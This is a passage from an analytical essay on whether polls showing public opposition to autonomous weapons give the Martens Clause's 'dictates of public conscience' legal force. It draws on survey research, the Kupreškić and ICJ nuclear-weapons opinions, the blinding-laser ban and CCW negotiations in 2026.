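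The score was almost unrelated to the average rating of the six uses. It predicted lower ratings for the one system that killed without human involvement, and this association was about eight times as strong. People who hold the objection therefore seem to apply it to the case it concerns and to judge satellite analysis or evacuation routes on other grounds. If they were just uneasy about technology or armies, their scores should have predicted lower ratings for all six uses. Jungherr and colleagues ran this comparison after their planned analysis, so it needs repeating. They expect the link to be even stronger for a weapon sent to attack, since the system they described was defensive.

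The high levels of agreement with the moral statements deserve more caution. All three were worded against the weapons, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. The researchers also did not ask whether people would still object if the weapons spared civilians. The survey suggests that part of the opposition Ipsos found was a specific moral judgement, but general optimism about AI was a stronger predictor of how people rated the autonomous system.

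Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, come closest to separating the questions that were confused in the earlier dispute. Using two large American surveys, they distinguished four kinds of reasoning, based on whether people had a moral conviction about autonomous weapons and whether they cared about the nature of the weapons or their effects. A person may be morally certain that machines must never kill, or just as certain that the right weapon is whichever kills the fewest civilians. Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents differed in their reasoning, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Either conviction could lead someone to tell Ipsos that the weapons cross a moral line, but only the belief that machines must never kill would commit that person to opposing a weapon that proved safer for civilians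 than a human soldier.

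## Would public opposition make autonomous weapons unlawful?

Even if the polls measure conscience, public opposition makes a weapon unlawful only if the Martens Clause gives conscience legal force. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and read the clause in three ways.

### Three readings of the clause

On the narrowest reading, the Martens Clause only restates that customary international law still binds states on matters that treaties don't cover. Theodor Meron (2000) notes in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* that the United States reads it this way. On this reading, a poll has no legal effect unless governments act on it.

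The jurist Antonio Cassese thought the Martens Clause began as a diplomatic expedient, but he still saw a modest use for it. He wrote that "in case of doubt" lawyers must interpret humanitarian rules to fit standards of humanity and the demands of public conscience. The rule of proportionality shows how this might work. Lawyers apply it by asking whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, given the expected harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch thinks a person has to make that judgement at the time of the attack. The military law scholars Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) answer in *Out of the loop* that people still make it, but earlier, when they program the weapon and when a commander sends it into battle. If the rule leaves room for both views, Cassese's approach would let lawyers use public conscience to choose between them. The Ipsos polls would help only a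 little, because Ipsos never asked whether a decision made at launch involves enough human judgement.

The broadest reading treats public conscience as an independent source of law, so that a weapon that offends it is unlawful for that reason alone. The ICRC came close to this reading in a 2006 guide for governments, which said that a weapon not covered by existing rules would breach the Martens clause if "determined per se to contravene" humanity or public conscience. A poll could be decisive on this reading, but somebody would still have to determine that the weapon contravenes public conscience. Robert Sparrow reports on the ICRC's blog that many people think the broad reading fails because it is hard to find out what the public conscience dictates.

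In practice, government lawyers are the first to decide whether a new weapon is lawful. Additional Protocol I requires each member state to review its own new weapons, and the United States, which never joined the Protocol, does so as a matter of policy. Under the US Air Force guidance described by Schmitt and Thurnher, lawyers ask whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. None of these questions concerns the public conscience. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want reviewers to consider the Martens Clause as well, but the government that wants the weapon would still judge what the public conscience demands.

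The main argument against the narrow reading is that it makes some of the clause's words redundant. Lawyers normally interpret a text so that each term has some meaning. The clause already names custom, so Human Rights Watch argues that the drafters had no reason to mention humanity and public conscience if these are merely parts of custom. This is a good objection to treating the clause as only a reminder, but it does not show that conscience is a source of law, since Cassese's reading also gives the words a function.

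Cassese himself rejected the broad reading in January 2000, as presiding judge in the Kupreškić case at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges wrote that international practice contradicts the idea that humanity and public conscience are "independent sources of international law", but that courts must at least refer to them whenever a humanitarian rule "is not sufficiently rigorous or precise".

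Tyler Evans explains in the *Hofstra Law Review* that to condemn a weapon under the rules of distinction or proportionality, a lawyer has to examine how armies use it and what it does. But public conscience, broadly interpreted, could rule out a whole class of weapons before anyone builds one, so Evans calls the clause a "tenuous but discernible threat" to autonomous weapons.

### Is there a gap in the law?

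Schmitt and Thurnher call the Martens Clause a "failsafe mechanism" for gaps in the law, which they think are rare, and say lawyers need not consider it in every case. The rules of distinction and proportionality already bind an army that uses autonomous weapons, so Schmitt and Thurnher consider the likelihood that a weapon would obey all the existing rules and still breach the clause "exceptionally low".

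Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the Harvard clinic, replied in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) that general rules are not enough. They quoted the American military tribunal at Nuremberg that tried the industrialist Alfried Krupp, which had called the Martens Clause a legal yardstick for use when "specific provisions" of the law do not cover "specific cases" in war. On this view, there is a gap because no specific provision deals with autonomous weapons. But hardly any new weapon has rules of its own at first, so the same reasoning would subject nearly all new weapons to the test of public conscience. Human Rights Watch might be content with that, since it values the clause as a protection against technology that treaty drafters could not foresee.

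Whether there is a gap in the law also depends on what people object to. The law already governs the risk that the machines will kill civilians by mistake. A weapon that cannot tell a farmer from a fighter is unlawful wherever the two are mixed, regardless of poll results. But someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill even an enemy soldier raises an issue that distinction and proportionality do not address, because those rules concern whom an attacker may target and how much harm civilians may suffer as a result. Schmitt and Thurnher's objection is therefore strong against the worry about mistakes but weak against the principled one.

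According to the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, the Martens Clause prevents anyone from assuming that whatever the treaties do not explicitly prohibit is permitted. Germany's military manual similarly states that an act is not "necessarily" allowed just because no treaty or custom forbids it. Neither statement means that such an act is prohibited.

### Who makes international law?

One objection is that only states make international law, so a survey of private citizens does not count until it influences governments. In a Duck of Minerva exchange about Charli Carpenter's survey, one participant wanted to put more weight on *opinio juris* than on "vox populi", the voice of the people. Another replied that "public conscience" was probably meant to let the humane impulses of the masses check the colder calculations of political and military elites, but admitted to being unsure of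 the history. The history offers little support for this reading, since the drafters were diplomats settling a quarrel about resistance to occupation. The reply's better point was that, in the survey, Americans who were richer, better educated or followed the news more closely were even more concerned about autonomous weapons than the wider public.

Human Rights Watch took its two kinds of evidence from Meron's article. Meron thought public opinion could influence how armies behave and help customary law to develop, and he saw public conscience as a reflection of *opinio juris*. But he concluded that, except in extreme cases, humanity and public conscience cannot by themselves make a weapon unlawful.

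The best reply to the objection comes from the Kupreškić judgment. The judges denied that conscience is an independent source of law, but said that a customary rule can emerge under pressure from the demands of humanity or public conscience even where state practice is scant or inconsistent. This makes a custom easier to prove and gives public opinion an indirect part in creating one. A custom still requires *opinio juris*, though, and the governments most interested in autonomous weapons deny that the law forbids them.

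In April 2015, the U.S. Delegation (2015) denied that the Martens Clause prohibits any particular weapon and argued that a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it. It added that nobody could say customary law prohibited lethal autonomous weapons, because governments still disagreed about how to define them. That second argument weakened in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). States can agree on a definition without agreeing on a ban, but it is now harder for them to cite disagreement over the definition as the reason there is no ban.

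The U.S. Delegation conceded that public conscience is relevant to ethics, and also said that humanity and public conscience might, "as time and practice develops", indicate "emerging norms and customs". So the U.S. position allows public conscience to become law if states change their practice first.

So far the practice of the leading military powers weighs against a customary ban on autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes an American working paper of 4 November 2026, which argues from "State practice" that autonomy in weapons can reduce risks to civilians. The working paper also says that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. If more armies adopt the weapons and defend them on these grounds, any custom that emerges is more likely to permit than forbid them.

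### The nuclear weapons opinion

The argument came closest to being tested in 1996, when the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on whether using nuclear weapons was legal. According to the dissenting judge Christopher Weeramantry, opponents of the weapons had sent the court about three million signatures. Some governments relied on the Martens Clause in their submissions.

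The judges wrote that the clause had "proved to be an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", a remark that Human Rights Watch quotes in its support. They used the clause to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, but they found no comprehensive ban on the weapons in treaties or customary law. They split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court advised that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to humanitarian law, but said it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. It based that general finding on established rules, such as the protection of civilians, and did not rely on the signatures.

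The court also considered the many General Assembly resolutions that had condemned nuclear weapons. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) quotes the Irish statesman Seán MacBride, who argued in 1984 that such resolutions, though not binding, "certainly do represent" the dictates of public conscience and so engage the clause. The judges instead looked for *opinio juris* in the resolutions and found too little of it, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained.

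Defenders of the broad reading can fairly answer that this was one advisory opinion from a divided court, about weapons on which several great powers had built their defence. They can add that, in Cassese's view, a majority of the states that appeared before the court had suggested, if only "implicitly or in a convoluted way", that the clause could create new sources of law. The broad reading therefore had some support among governments, which make international law. But the court did not adopt it, and no court has yet banned a weapon because of public conscience alone. The judges in the Krupp case, whose words are the most helpful to campaigners, were dealing with plunder and forced labour.

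### Conscience as a reason for new law

Even if they lose this argument, campaigners can use the polls to support the weaker claim that public conscience gives states a reason to write a treaty. They can cite a precedent from 1995, when the members of the CCW banned the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely.

The ICRC began gathering experts to discuss blinding lasers before a ban was proposed. At a round table in 1991, its lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that governments could restrict a weapon on policy grounds, and that in doing so they should take particular account of the criteria in the Martens Clause. Several speakers at the ICRC's meetings called weapons designed to blind "socially unacceptable". The ICRC then ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. At the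 1995 review conference, representatives of UN agencies and civil society called the lasers "inhumane" and "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity". That December, the European Parliament declared that deliberate blinding violated custom, humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience", in a resolution urging states to ratify the ban they had just adopted.

The ban on blinding lasers is good evidence that appeals to conscience can help produce a treaty. It is weaker evidence about polls, since Human Rights Watch mentions none in its account of the ban. It also does not show that the Martens Clause had already made the lasers illegal. States may write a treaty to clarify the law or to change it, and the European Parliament's declaration came only after they had agreed on one. In 2018, the ICRC similarly left open whether the clause is a binding yardstick or an ethical guideline, but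 said that humanity and public conscience had "triggered the negotiation of specific treaties" on weapons.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is also imperfect. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would change war far more than blinding lasers, which makes a ban more urgent, but their greater military importance also makes a ban harder to obtain. No army depended on blinding lasers, so governments gave up little by renouncing them, whereas autonomous drones already matter in Ukraine's defence.

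The weaker claim hardly depends on the Martens Clause, since governments can act on moral opposition without it. Human Rights Watch believes the clause adds "a legal obligation on states to consider moral issues". Even if it does, a government could meet that obligation by considering public opposition and still decide that the weapons would save more lives than they take.

### What governments did in 2026

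Human Rights Watch also treats governments' positions as evidence of the public conscience. By July 2018, more than 100 states had called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, many more than wanted an outright ban. Edwards reports that by November 2026 the Campaign counted 130 supporters of a binding instrument and about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

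That autumn, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. By MacBride's reasoning, a vote of that size would be strong evidence of what the public conscience dictates, but it is weaker evidence that the weapons are already unlawful. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, and a government may ask for new rules because it thinks the existing ones permit the weapons. A government might instead believe that the weapons are already illegal and want a treaty to remove any doubt, but its vote would count as *opinio juris* only if it stated that belief.

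The CCW's review conference in November required consensus, so the number of supporters mattered much less there. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on the weapons. The United States had suggested five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise mandate that gives delegates until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

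Neither that report nor the account Edwards gave as the conference opened mentions the polls or the Martens Clause. Some delegates may well have cited the clause in speeches that journalists did not cover, particularly as the CCW's preamble contains a version of it. But the advocates whom reporters quoted made other arguments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a message to the delegates, according to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the meeting that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

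The moral language of the earlier campaign had survived. When the UN and the Red Cross appealed for rules in August, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, came closest to the old argument from the polls when she told Newsweek that "a clear global majority has spoken" against letting machines decide to kill. But she contrasted that majority with the "handful of governments" blocking progress, so she probably meant a majority of states.
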